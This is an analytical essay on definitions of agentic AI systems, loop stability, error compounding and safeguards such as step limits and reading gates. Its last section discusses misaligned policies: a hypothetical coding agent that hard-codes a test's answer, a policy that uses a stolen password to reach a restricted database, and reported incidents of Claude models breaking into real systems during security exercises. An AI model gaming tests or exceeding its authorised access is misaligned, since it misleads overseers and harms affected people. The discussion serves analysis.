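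Grading the registered systems would not help with harmful systems that have no loop. Suppose a bank's software queries a model once to decide whether to approve a loan, then acts on the output. The decision is consequential but involves no loop, so the trigger doesn't apply, however many applicants the software wrongly rejects. For a similar reason, it doesn't cover the planning assistant either. Rules about lending or military planning would have to cover these systems, whether or not they are called agentic.

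A developer could also try to avoid the trigger by having the program take one step, save its state and exit, while a timer elsewhere restarts it a minute later. Its own code would contain no loop, but the program and the timer together would behave like the original agent. To prevent this, the law would have to define the system as everything that keeps the cycle going, including software that another company runs. An official checking compliance would then need access to more than one company's code.

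## Testing the conditions on cases

Mishra and colleagues call their four conditions necessary "to classify a system as Agentic RAG", which is a narrower label than "agentic". A robot without a memory isn't a counterexample to that claim, because it isn't a retrieval system. It could be a counterexample to the broader claim that every agentic system has the four features, which matters for a law or benchmark covering all kinds of agents. One way to test either claim is to remove one feature at a time and see whether the system still deserves the label.

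### Removing one condition at a time

The usual examples of agents with almost no memory are the robots that Rodney Brooks and his students built at MIT in the 1980s. As Ferreira recounts in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour doesn't always need a detailed internal model of the world, and he linked perception to action through layers of simple control. One of the robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans. When its wheels stopped in front of a can, the arm's module responded to the wheels standing still and the arm began to reach, so no other module had to send it information about the can. Franklin and Graesser count both Herbert and each of its layers as agents.

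Herbert isn't a clear counterexample, though, because *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence (BBAI)* describes the modules in Brooks's original design as finite state machines, devices whose next step depends on which of a few internal states they are in. Those states are a very small working memory. But we can easily imagine a robot with no working memory, whose motors respond only to the current sensor readings, so the condition fails for agents in general if merely possible cases count.

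When a system can see the whole situation at every step, as in an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy that ignores the past always does as well as any other. Memory helps when part of the situation is hidden, which is why Mishra and colleagues require it. A search system never sees the whole document collection, so requiring memory makes sense for retrieval.

A chess program that plays full games has a loop and keeps track of the position, but it doesn't call a search engine or edit files. A defender of tool mediation could reply that the chess server is a tool, since the program sends it moves and gets moves back. This reply is harder to make for a program that plays both sides, because its board, rules and opponent are all internal. Ferreira gives such a program as an example of an autonomous agent. One could still draw the system's boundary around the part that picks the moves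 and call everything else a tool, but then "tool" just means "environment".

That would make the condition nearly empty. Franklin and Graesser raise a similar problem for a textbook definition of an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving and acting on an environment. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent. Tool mediation in any useful sense is therefore not necessary for agents in general. The chess program is not evidence against the original condition, though, because that condition requires the retriever to be an explicit function call.

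It is harder to judge whether an agentic system must act repeatedly. Suppose a model reads the sensor log of a chemical plant and may make exactly one tool call, to close a valve or leave it open. The mouse in Kenton and colleagues' example also makes a single choice on each run, and they count it as an agent because it would choose differently if the cheese moved. They criticise a rival definition partly because it can't handle such cases. Under that definition, an agent's behaviour becomes shorter to describe once we know its objective, but a choice between left and right is already too short to compress.

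On the goal view, a loop within the run is not necessary, although the mouse does need repeated trials to learn where the cheese is. A loop probably is necessary for a system to be "agentic" as developers use the word. Bent quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who gives prompting a model once as his example of what is clearly not an agent. Ng may have been thinking of a model that only returns text, so his remark doesn't quite settle the valve case.

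Mishra and colleagues call the condition on queries "Dynamic Retrieval", and it covers only retrieval queries. A coding agent that already knows which file to change can edit it, run the tests and edit again without searching for anything, and developers would call it agentic. Bent's robot vacuum cleaner also counts as an agent, though it sends no queries. The condition is easy to generalise by requiring instead that a system work out the content of its actions while it runs, using what it has in memory. The coding agent meets this version because its second edit depends on the failed test, and the vacuum cleaner meets it because its route depends on its map.

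Read literally, the "stochastic policy" in the first condition excludes a search agent whose model always picks the most probable token. It would be odd if this setting stopped the system from being agentic and a slight increase in randomness made it agentic again. Removing randomness is the only one of the five removals that refutes a condition for retrieval systems as well as for agents in general.

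Mishra and colleagues' objective gives another reason to drop the requirement of randomness. A random policy amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones, so its expected score is an average of theirs and can't exceed the best of them. In the earlier example with λ at 0.05, the loop scored 0.70 and the single fetch scored 0.45. A policy that tossed a coin between them would score 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.575, which is worse than always looping. For an agent that remembers its whole run, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, and a definition that required randomness would exclude it. Randomness can help an agent with a poor memory, such as a robot that would otherwise keep turning into the same corner. Kenton and colleagues avoid the problem by writing a decision rule as a function of the available information and a source of noise, which the rule need not use.

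### A script that meets all four conditions

Suppose a company wants to know who ultimately owns its suppliers, and a programmer writes a short script, with no language model, to find out. The script puts a supplier's name into the template "owner of ___", sends the request to a business register, stores the reply, and repeats the process with the stored name. Starting from Harbour Cafés, it might find that Tidewater Foods owns Harbour Cafés and that Northgate Holdings owns Tidewater Foods. The register lists no owner for Northgate Holdings, so the script stops.

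The script has a loop and uses an outside tool. It stores the chain of owners from step to step. It also generates queries from memory at run time, since its second request contains a name the programmer didn't know. It answers a question with several hops, much like the one about Versus. But few people would call it agentic, because the programmer settled everything except the names. The script is therefore a counterexample to the claim that the four conditions are jointly sufficient. Mishra and colleagues commit themselves to this claim when they announce a definition by "necessary and sufficient conditions", even though they call the four listed features only necessary.

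The script has a policy in the general sense, which is any rule that maps memory to the next action. If the last reply names an owner, the script looks up that owner, and otherwise it stops. So that claim can't be defended by saying that the script lacks the policy the first condition requires. The rule isn't random, but making the script pick between two registers at random would not make it any more agentic.

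Mishra and colleagues define their policy more narrowly, as one "parameterized by the LLM". This definition excludes the script as it stands, but not a version in which a language model rewords each request before the script sends it. Excluding that version too requires that the language model select the action, meaning whether to retrieve, reason, use a tool or stop. In the paper's formal model, the language model does select it, since each action is sampled from the policy. On this reading, "iterative control" already includes the control view. Mishra and colleagues come close to saying so when they write that the mark of Agentic RAG is "the presence of an autonomous control policy", not the presence of a retriever.

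The narrow reading deals with the script, but it loses much of the structural view's appeal, because an inspector who found a loop, a search tool and a memory store would still have to work out what selects each step. It also conflicts with the survey's own table of archetypes, which lists the policy of basic one-shot RAG as "heuristic" and that of the group containing IRCoT as "heuristic/hybrid". In that table, a policy can apparently be a hand-written rule.

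The broad reading gives conditions that are easy to check but not sufficient. The narrow reading may give sufficient conditions for retrieval systems, but only because the word "policy" implies a requirement that the list doesn't state. Adding a fifth condition, that the model selects the kind of step, would be clearer.

Ferreira would expect any list of parts to fail like this. He argues that agency depends on how a system's parts are organised, and that a workflow can use its tools efficiently and still fail to take context into account. But his own account also includes a list of requirements. A system is not an agent if it completely lacks any one of perception, intent, constraint, feedback and what he calls affective-conative inference, which is a way of weighing what matters now in light of the system's commitments.

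The ownership script arguably has four of the five elements on Ferreira's list. It receives replies from the register, has an aim that the programmer gave it, can do only what the code allows, and uses each reply to form the next request. Ferreira's list excludes it only because it lacks the weighing. The structural list also excludes the script because of a single element if "policy" has its narrow meaning. The weighing is much harder to find in source code than a rule for selecting steps.

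### Eight systems and four definitions

To compare the views on the same systems, each view needs a definite test:

- **Structural:** the four conditions, with "policy" in the broad sense and no requirement of randomness.
- **Control:** whether a model selects the kind of step that comes next in light of what it has found, which is roughly the test that Tang and colleagues use.
- **Goal:** Kenton and colleagues' causal test, applied to the finished system. Including the designers would make even a thermostat an agent.
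- **Threshold:** Bent's three requirements, which are a lasting effect on the environment, the pursuit of a goal through several steps, and a record of the environment's state that carries over.

"Disputed" means that authors disagree or that the answer depends on a detail of the design.

| System | Structural | Control | Goal | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot retrieval | No | No | No | No |
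| FLARE | Disputed | No | No | No |
| IRCoT | Yes | No | No | No |
| Model-directed search agent | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Kubernetes operator | Disputed | No | No | Disputed |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Chatbot with stored memory | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | No |

FLARE passes the structural test on the broad reading of "policy", but Mishra and colleagues exclude it.

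Like Codex, the search agent is a disputed case on the goal view because its parameters are frozen while its prompt changes. FLARE and IRCoT have less room to adapt. As Jiang and colleagues explain, FLARE drafts each sentence without the retrieved documents, so useless documents can affect whether it searches again only if they influenced the sentences it has already written. IRCoT searches after every sentence until it stops, however poor the results.

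The threshold test is difficult for the search agent because reading documents doesn't change them. In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) rate systems from 0 to 3 on eight dimensions, where 0 means "non-agentic". They give OpenAI's Deep Research, a similar system, a 0 for interactivity because it only retrieves and summarises material. Bent's notion of an environment is broad enough to include abstract ones, such as a space of mathematical theorems, so one could argue that the agent changes a body of collected evidence. That seems a stretch, since the evidence is part of the agent's own memory.

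The structural dispute over the Kubernetes operator is whether a request that follows a template counts as a query composed at run time. The ownership script passes the structural test on the assumption that such a request counts, so anyone who excludes the operator for this reason should exclude the script too. The threshold dispute is about planning, because Bent rules out purely reactive systems and an operator that only restarts crashed programs looks reactive. But some operators upgrade a group of databases one at a time, waiting for each to recover before starting the next. That is at least as much of a multi-step strategy as a robot vacuum cleaner's return to its charger, which Bent accepts.

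The chess program's classification is disputed in three columns. On the structural view, it depends on whether a chess server counts as a tool and a move as a query. On the control view, the program selects every move, but the kind of step is always the same, and Foster would probably class it as a planner because its designers gave it a complete model of the game. On the goal view, the answer depends on how the program works. Suppose the rules changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins. A trained network with frozen parameters would keep playing for checkmate, while a program that looks ahead by applying the rules would change its moves once someone gave it the new rules. The threshold column is easier to fill in because the program makes lasting changes to the board, plans several moves ahead and keeps track of the position.

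"A chatbot with stored memory" could describe two designs. In one, ordinary software adds saved notes to every prompt, and the model only writes replies. This design composes no queries at run time and gives the model no control over the next step. In the other, the model can save notes and search them several times before it replies. This makes it a small search agent, so it passes both the structural and the control tests. Whether it passes on the goal view is unclear, for the same reason as with the search agent. Bent says that simple chatbots fail the threshold test because they keep no lasting state and have no real effect on their environment. Stored memory gives them lasting state but still no real effect on their environment.

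One-shot retrieval and the thermostat fail all four tests, and no system in the table clearly passes all four. A coding agent such as Codex would come closest. It would pass the structural, control and threshold tests, but whether it passes the goal test would be disputed, again because its parameters are frozen.

### "Agentic" as a cluster of features

Perhaps "agentic" has no strict necessary conditions. Ludwig Wittgenstein made the same point about the word "game". Chess, football and solitaire resemble one another in various ways, but no single feature makes them all games. "Agentic" would then be a cluster term, where a loop, tools, memory, model control and the pursuit of a goal each count towards the label but none is required.

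The history of the word gives this some support. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) quotes a joke by Wooldridge and Jennings that "what is an agent?" embarrasses their field just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers. It also finds that some current product descriptions don't make clear whether a simple prompt-and-response system counts as an agent. Franklin and Graesser thought that only mathematical concepts have precise boundaries, and they predicted that their own definition would fail in borderline cases. They also quote the textbook writers Russell and Norvig, who called the idea of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and did not expect it to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

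Wissuchek and Zschech's scheme shows how a cluster term could work in practice. They divide their eight dimensions equally between cognitive agency and environmental agency, and they count a total of 6 or more in either group as high. Deep Research scores 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 7 for cognitive agency and 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3 for environmental agency. They classify it as a "research agent" because its high scores on other dimensions make up for its 0 for interactivity.

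A cluster rule solves the problems with necessity but not the problem with sufficiency. Suppose the label applies to any system with at least three of the four structural features. The coding agent that never searches then qualifies, but so does the ownership script, which has all four.

Adding model control as a fifth feature makes it a strict necessary condition under any rule that excludes the script. The script has the other four features, so if extra features never count against a system, no system without model control can do better than the script. A rule that excludes the script must therefore exclude all of those systems. The solution is to add another feature that the script lacks, such as being able to handle a reply that no rule covers, and to let either feature substitute for the other.

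For a regulator, the main problem with a cluster term is that developers can't easily predict whether a rule applies to them. A fixed scoring system would help, but small judgments could still decide the result. Wissuchek and Zschech scored Microsoft's Copilot Agents, as they stood in February 2025, at 5 for cognitive agency and 6 for environmental agency. One more point for cognitive agency would have moved them from "task agent" to "complex agent", and one point less for environmental agency would have made them a "simple agent". The researchers also had to estimate some scores because the companies had not published enough information. If legal duties depended on the result, companies would have good reason to dispute even a single point.

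For a regulator, a cluster rule has the advantage of being harder to avoid. If a law applied only to systems with all four features, a developer could avoid it by removing one. Under a three-out-of-four rule, the developer would have to remove two, which would probably make the product much worse.

Benchmark designers have a different problem, because two systems that fall under a cluster term may have little in common. If any two of the four structural features were enough, a chess program with a loop and memory would qualify. So would a program that writes one search query, sends it to a search engine and prints the results. The two programs share none of the four features, so no test of a particular feature would suit both. Bent describes a real case from a single AI conference, where one paper used "agents" for a hierarchy of language models that make medical decisions and another used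 it for systems that learn by reward to play hide and seek.

Bent also reports that benchmark designers have produced competing tests, each based on its creators' unstated assumptions about what an agent is. A designer can avoid this by listing the features each task needs, such as a tool interface or memory between steps, and reporting results only for systems that have them. The benchmark then doesn't depend on what "agentic" means, though its scores will cover fewer systems than the word might suggest in a title.

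## Why a control loop does not guarantee stability

Agreeing on which systems are agentic would not tell us how they behave. A loop is stable if it tends to shrink errors and reach a sound stopping point, instead of drifting, repeating itself or making errors larger. Having a loop does not guarantee stability, as a simple example shows.

Suppose two control loops have the same parts, connected in the same way, and each step multiplies the remaining error by a number k that differs between the loops. After 20 steps, the error is k²⁰ times its original size. If k is 0.8, about 1% of the error is left. If k is 1.1, the error has grown to 6.7 times its original size. A diagram of the two loops would look identical, so it can't show which one is stable.

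The value of k depends on what happens within each step, which for a language-model agent varies with the model, the prompt and the task. An inspector therefore can't determine k by finding a loop, a search tool and a memory store in the source code, which is a reason not to count k as part of the structure.

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) describes a similar test with a real model. In each of two loops, which differed only in the prompt, a small language model rewrote a sentence about music 50 times, with each output becoming the next input. The first prompt asked for a slightly more fluent sentence with the same meaning. Each new sentence stayed close to the previous one (0.82 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the same), and similarity to the original settled at about 0.75. The second prompt asked the model to summarise the sentence and negate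 its main idea. Similarity between successive sentences was mostly 0.2 to 0.6, and the text never settled.

These loops used no tools, and the second prompt asked for large changes, so the wandering was not a malfunction. Tacheny also measured whether the text settled but not whether it was true, and a loop that settles on a false sentence has not reached a sound stopping point.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

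If an agent gets each step right with probability 0.98 and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent can take about ln s / ln p steps before its chance of success falls to s, where p is the chance of getting one step right. For a 50% chance of success, that gives 34 steps when p is 0.98 and 69 when p is 0.99. A gain of one percentage point in per-step accuracy can therefore double the length of task an agent can complete, because it halves the error rate.

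An agent in a loop may also notice and correct a mistake. Suppose that at each step it goes off track with probability 0.02 if it is on track, and recovers with probability 0.2 if it is off track. In the long run, it must go off track as often as it recovers. If x is the share of time it spends on track, then 0.02x = 0.2(1 − x), which gives x = 0.2/0.22, or about 91%. The probability that the agent is on track gets very close to this figure well before step 50.

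Two agents with the same error rate can therefore have a 36% or a 91% chance of being on track at step 50, depending on whether they recover. A loop makes recovery possible but doesn't determine how likely it is. The 91% figure holds only if the agent can undo every mistake. If even a few mistakes are permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file, the chance of being on track falls towards zero as the run gets longer.

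Both calculations assume that the probabilities never change and that earlier mistakes have no effect on later ones, except by putting the agent off track. Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions with a very simple task. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and at each turn told them to look up a given word and add its number to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

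To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history to contain more or fewer wrong totals. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attribute to the length of the text. Adding wrong totals lowered it further. They use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its earlier ones are in the history. Larger models were affected at least as much, but models that reason before answering did not show the effect. All of these models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that errors can depend on one another than of current error rates.

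Stability also depends on the kind of step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models from the same family could maintain a counter that they wrote out and increased by 1 each time, although they had failed at the running total. But inserting blocks of extra text damaged the counter much more than it damaged the work within each step.

The failure rate might also fall during a run. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would then succeed at about 80% of 20-minute tasks. In 2026, Ord concluded instead that the failure rate declines as a task goes on.

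*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates across many different tasks can't establish this either. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 1% chance. The average failure rate per step starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed, so 87% of the surviving runs are on easy tasks and the average is about 2.2%. The failure rate appears to fall, although it is constant within every task.

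### Query drift and cascading errors

Mishra and colleagues describe several ways a loop can make errors worse. One is retrieval drift, in which the agent's queries gradually move away from what the user wanted to know. For example, an agent asked why the founder of Versus died might search for Gianni Versace, then for his company, then for the company's present owners. Each query follows sensibly from the last, but the third no longer helps answer the question.

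How queries change during a run is easier to measure than whether they have moved away from the user's question. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that queries became more specific with each round and took more of their words from earlier results. This makes two-hop questions answerable, but it also lets a misleading result influence the next search.

Agents may repeat earlier work more often than they stray from the task. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 runs of a search agent that received ten documents per search. On average, 7.6 of the ten were new at the second search, 6.6 at the third, and only 3.9 from the eighth on. Queries from the same run also stayed much more alike than queries from different runs. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) examined 14.44 million real search requests and found that agents tended to refine a query or move to a neighbouring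 aspect of the topic. They less often broadened the search or went back, which is harmful if the first query was wrong.

A system can make large changes between queries and still perform well. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) defines drift as the distance between one query and the next, and finds that systems with more drift answered more questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a median drift of 0.38, compared with 0.10 for the much weaker GPT-4.1 Nano. This doesn't show that rewording helps, because better models may be better at both rewording and answering. But a monitor that treated every large change as a fault would flag some of the best systems.

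Tool errors can cascade because one step's output becomes the next step's input. Suppose an agent tracing who owns a supplier gets the message "no record available" because the business register is down. If it takes this to mean the supplier has no owner, it may file the supplier as independent and leave it out of every later check. Mishra and colleagues also describe a loop in which a model invents a claim, searches for it and finds passages that seem to support it.

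Such errors get harder to correct as more work depends on them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) gives the examples of a missing filter and a wrong ID, which can go unnoticed through many later steps. As runs get longer, agents increasingly make small local repairs instead of rechecking their assumptions. The final result can then be wrong even though it is consistent with everything else the agent has produced. The chance of recovery, a constant 0.2 in the earlier calculation, therefore shrinks with time.

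### Repetition and self-review

Some agents get stuck repeating themselves. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) count a run as looping if the agent makes the same tool call twice and gets the same result. They tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on tasks that require many tool calls. It looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history, and in 57.3% when software replaced older parts of the history with a summary, as coding agents such as Codex do on long jobs.

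Agents repeat tool calls partly because they lose information about earlier ones. When Chen and colleagues removed the record of the latest tool call from the prompt, the model repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was there. But in a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call whose record was still verbatim in the prompt. State persistence therefore keeps information available but does not guarantee that the model will use it.

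Across six Qwen and Gemini models, an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without loops. Loops may cause failure, or hard tasks may cause both. Some evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' remedy, which trained each model to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the one that continued it. For Qwen3-8B, the training cut the share of looping runs from 57.3% to 6.1%, but success rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For the larger Qwen3-32B, looping fell from 38.5% to 12.9% and success rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Loops therefore seem to have been mostly a symptom, though a wasteful one, in the smaller model and partly a cause of failure in the larger one.

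An agent can repeat actions and still succeed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted an action as repeated if the agent had already taken it at least twice in the same situation. Of 334 runs in three simulated environments, 159 contained such repeats, and 24 of those succeeded. *TIDE* (2026) concludes that minimising loops is necessary but not sufficient for an agent to improve much during a task. However, its evidence for necessity is only a correlation between frequent loops and little improvement.

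A little randomness may help an agent escape a loop. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) had a language model choose which joint to move, and found a correlation of −0.69 between looping and success. Moderate noise in the model's observations was associated with fewer loops and more success, although one might expect better information to make a system more stable.

Self-review should increase the chance of recovery, but Mishra and colleagues point out that a reviewer built on the same model as the writer may share its biases, and so approve wrong answers or reject right ones. If a shared bias lowered the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.02 per step, the agent in the earlier example would be on track 50% of the time instead of 91%. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) similarly warns that repeated reflection may entrench an early bias. Such a loop could look stable from outside because its answer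 stops changing.

### A stability budget from control theory

Control theory is the mathematics of systems that measure a result and correct it, such as cruise control. Mishra and colleagues say that retrieval loops have no proofs of convergence and suggest control theory as one way to get them. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) applies control theory to AI agents that run physical systems such as vehicles. It defines agency as authority to change parts of the controller during operation, so a machine that runs unattended with a fixed rule is autonomous but has no agency.

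Their analysis uses a Lyapunov function, a number that measures how far the system is from its target. With everything else fixed, the controller shrinks this number at a rate of at least γ. Each power that the agent has can use up some of that rate:

| What the agent does while running | Effect on the closed loop | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adapts the controller's settings | The rule changes while the system is still responding to it | L₁ρ, where ρ is the speed of adaptation |
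| Switches strategy | Each switch can multiply the distance measure by up to ν₁ | (ln ν₁)/T₁, where T₁ is the average time between switches |
| Waits for tools or reasoning | It acts on old information | βD, where D is the longest total delay |
| Reconfigures its workflow | Adding or removing a component disturbs the internal state | (ln ν₂)/T₂, where T₂ is the average time between changes |
| Revises its goals or design | The target itself moves | L₂η, where η is the speed of revision |

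L₁, L₂ and β measure how sensitive the system is to each change. Eslami and Yu prove that the system settles at its target if γ is greater than the sum of the five terms. They call this condition a stability budget, because an agent that adapts faster has to switch less often or respond with less delay.

Over t seconds, the controller shrinks the distance measure by a factor of e^(−γt), but the agent also switches about t/T₁ times, and each switch can multiply the measure by ν₁. The measure is therefore guaranteed to shrink overall only if γ is greater than (ln ν₁)/T₁. In Eslami and Yu's simulation, γ is 0.609 and ν₁ is 2.2, so the guarantee requires the agent to wait more than about 1.3 seconds between switches on average.

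The paper then simulates adaptation, delay and switching together. With slow adaptation, a delay of 0.03 seconds and 4 seconds between switches, the three effects reduce the margin by 0.120, 0.075 and 0.197. This leaves a margin of 0.217, and the system settles. With fast adaptation, a delay of 0.20 seconds and 0.4 seconds between switches, the reductions total 5.271 and the system diverges. The two cases have the same components and connections and differ only in speed, much like the loops with different values of k.

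In another simulation, two control designs each keep the system stable on their own, but switching between them too often makes it unstable. Testing each design separately would not have revealed this instability. The simulation is an example of Miehling and colleagues' general argument that a system's behaviour depends on how its parts interact.

Staying within the budget is sufficient for stability, but a system that exceeds it may still be stable, and Eslami and Yu call the condition conservative. They nevertheless describe a negative margin as a reliable early sign of instability. The theorem does not establish this, and their evidence is one stable and one unstable run of the combined simulation.

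The budget is also hard to apply to a language-model agent. It requires numbers such as L₁, which Eslami and Yu acknowledge may be difficult to establish when a language model makes the decisions. They set the ambiguity of language to zero, although misreading an instruction or a document is one of the main ways such agents go wrong. They leave to future work a less conservative condition, more complete guarantees of stability and performance, systems with several agents, and errors of interpretation. A research agent has no obvious equivalent of distance from the target, since nobody can measure how far it is from a true answer without knowing the answer.

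### What added structure can guarantee

Some structural features do provide guarantees. Eslami and Yu prove that hysteresis, a gap between the points at which a controller switches one way and back, ensures a minimum time between switches. Suppose the controller changes strategy when a score rises to h and changes back only when it falls to −h. If the score can't change by more than M per second, at least 2h/M seconds must pass between switches. A wide enough gap therefore keeps switching within the budget.

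A step limit guarantees that a loop halts if the limit covers the whole loop and every step finishes. Hou and colleagues point out that the common agent frameworks offer limits, but that developers leave them out, set them ineffectively or put them in the wrong place. For example, a limit of ten tool calls per attempt won't stop the program if another part of it keeps starting new attempts. A tool call that might never return also needs a time limit.

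Halting the agent may not halt everything it has started. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email, a chat service and files responded to harmless requests by starting background processes that had no stopping condition. A step limit also has no effect on the quality of the result. With a limit of 20 steps, the loop with k at 1.1 halts with an error 6.7 times larger than it began with.

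Blocking repeated actions has a similarly narrow effect. Chen and colleagues tested software that returned the earlier result instead of running an identical tool call again. Qwen3-8B still proposed repeats in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as before, and its success rate was 25.3%, compared with 25.1% without the blocker.

In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) gave a search agent two tools, one that searched a collection and returned five short snippets and one that opened a full passage. The agent sometimes answered from a plausible snippet without opening anything. They tested a gate that rejects any final answer if the agent has not opened a passage, and tells it to open one first. The model, the search engine and the amount of reasoning stay the same.

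In the main experiment, Roh and Han ran 1,000 questions from each of three sets of multi-step questions under four conditions, for a total of 12,000 runs: GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 mini with medium reasoning, and GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning and the gate. In a smaller test on 100 questions per set, they added the gate to GPT-5 mini with medium reasoning.

| Question set | Minimal reasoning, no gate | Minimal reasoning, with gate | Effect of the gate at medium reasoning |
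|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.6% right | 82.8% right | No change |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64.4% right | 69.7% right | 7 points lower |
| MuSiQue | 34.2% right | 43.6% right | 4 points lower |

The gate helped most where the agent had often skipped reading. On questions the agent had answered without reading anything, forcing it to read raised accuracy by 14.9 to 19.9 points. Adding the text of the top search result to the prompt worked less well, changing accuracy by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points on the three sets. Roh and Han think it matters that the agent opens a passage itself, but they don't regard this as proved.

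More reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to more reading. Medium reasoning made GPT-5 mini read more reliably, but when Roh and Han gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget for hidden reasoning, the rate at which it answered without reading rose by 5.7, 24.8 and 42.6 points on the three sets, and it got fewer questions right.

The losses at medium reasoning show how two safeguards can interfere with each other even when both work as intended. The agent had a limit of ten rounds. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, adding the gate raised the share of runs that reached this limit from 15% to 35%. In all eight cases where the gate turned a right answer into a wrong one, the agent ran out of rounds and gave an incomplete answer or none. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test had only 100 questions.

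The gate guarantees that an agent opens at least one passage before it answers, but not that it opens the right passage or enough of them. An agent asked how the founder of Versus died could read only the passage that names Gianni Versace, pass the gate and guess the answer. Even with the gate, GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning got between 17% and 56% of the answers wrong, and Roh and Han say that the gate does not ensure correctness.

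A gate that checks the answer itself can guarantee more. If a system may release a mathematical proof only after a sound proof checker accepts it, every proof it releases is valid, however badly the loop behaved beforehand. The system might still never find a proof. But most tasks have no such checker. A developer could prevent a coding agent from stopping until the project's tests pass, but this would guarantee only that the code passes those tests.

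## Failure through a misaligned policy

Suppose two coding agents have the same loop, tools and memory but use different language models as their policies. Each must keep working until a company's payroll program passes all its tests, and one test fails because the program miscalculates overtime. One agent corrects the calculation. The other adds a line that returns the expected figure whenever the program receives that test's input. Both agents stop with every test passing, but the second agent's program still underpays the staff.

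### Swapping the policy

The example follows a general argument:

1. Two systems have the same loop, tools and memory, and differ only in their policies.
2. The four conditions require a policy but don't specify which one, so both systems meet them equally.
3. One system is safe and the other is not.
4. Meeting the four conditions therefore does not guarantee safety.

The unsafe system alone is enough to disprove the guarantee. Comparing it with a safe system that differs only in its policy shows that the policy is responsible for the difference in safety. The safe system also disproves the opposite claim, that a loop, tools and memory are enough to make a system dangerous.

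The argument doesn't rule out a structural condition that guarantees safety, since some structures might leave even the worst policy with nothing harmful to do. Its third step also needs evidence. Cases where only the model changes are hard to find in ordinary use, because developers adapt their prompts and software to each model. The best evidence therefore comes from putting different models through the same test.

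### An objective with no term for harm

Mishra and colleagues define a policy's objective as answer quality minus cost. This makes the problem worse because the objective ignores harm. Two runs that end in the same answer get the same quality score, whatever the agent did along the way.

Suppose an agent has to find a sales figure. One policy searches the reports that the agent has permission to read and takes six steps. Another finds a colleague's password in a file, uses it to open a restricted database, and takes two steps. Both get the right answer, which scores 1. If the objective subtracts 0.05 for each step, the first policy scores 1 − 0.05 × 6 = 0.70 and the second scores 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.90. Training that improved the score would therefore make unauthorized access more likely.

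One repair is to subtract a penalty, κ, for each intrusion. The intruder then scores 0.90 − κ, and the honest policy scores higher if κ is above 0.20. But the intruder can still score higher if intruding saves enough steps. If the honest search took 16 steps, it would score 0.20, and κ would have to be above 0.70.

Another repair is to rule out policies whose chance of causing harm exceeds a fixed limit, then pick the best of the rest. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* takes this kind of approach by listing constraints, such as safety and privacy, separately from an agent's goals and budgets. But both repairs cover only the harms that someone thought to describe. The survey also warns of reward hacking, in which a system trained by reward exploits a badly specified objective instead of doing what its designers intended.

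In fairness, Mishra and colleagues wrote their objective for systems that mostly read documents, and they say that such systems need separate safety frameworks.

### Misaligned, mistaken or obedient

A policy is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its principals, the people it acts for, want. A policy can also cause harm through incompetence, when it pursues what they want but gets it wrong, or by doing exactly what someone asks when the request is harmful.

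For example, an agent might delete a company's customer records for any of these reasons. If it misreads a date and deletes this year's records instead of expired ones, it is mistaken. If it deletes them because a manager told it to destroy evidence before an audit, it is obedient. If it was told to free some disk space but keep all records, and it deletes them because that is quickest, it is misaligned. These failures need different remedies. A more capable model might read the date correctly, but it could also carry out the manager's order more effectively.

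One way to tell a mistake from misalignment is to correct the agent's information and see whether it acts differently, much as Kenton and colleagues did by moving the mouse's cheese. Anthropic did this in 2026 after finding four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

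Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Its researchers then restarted runs from chosen points with edited evidence. Two of the models responded differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
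- Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

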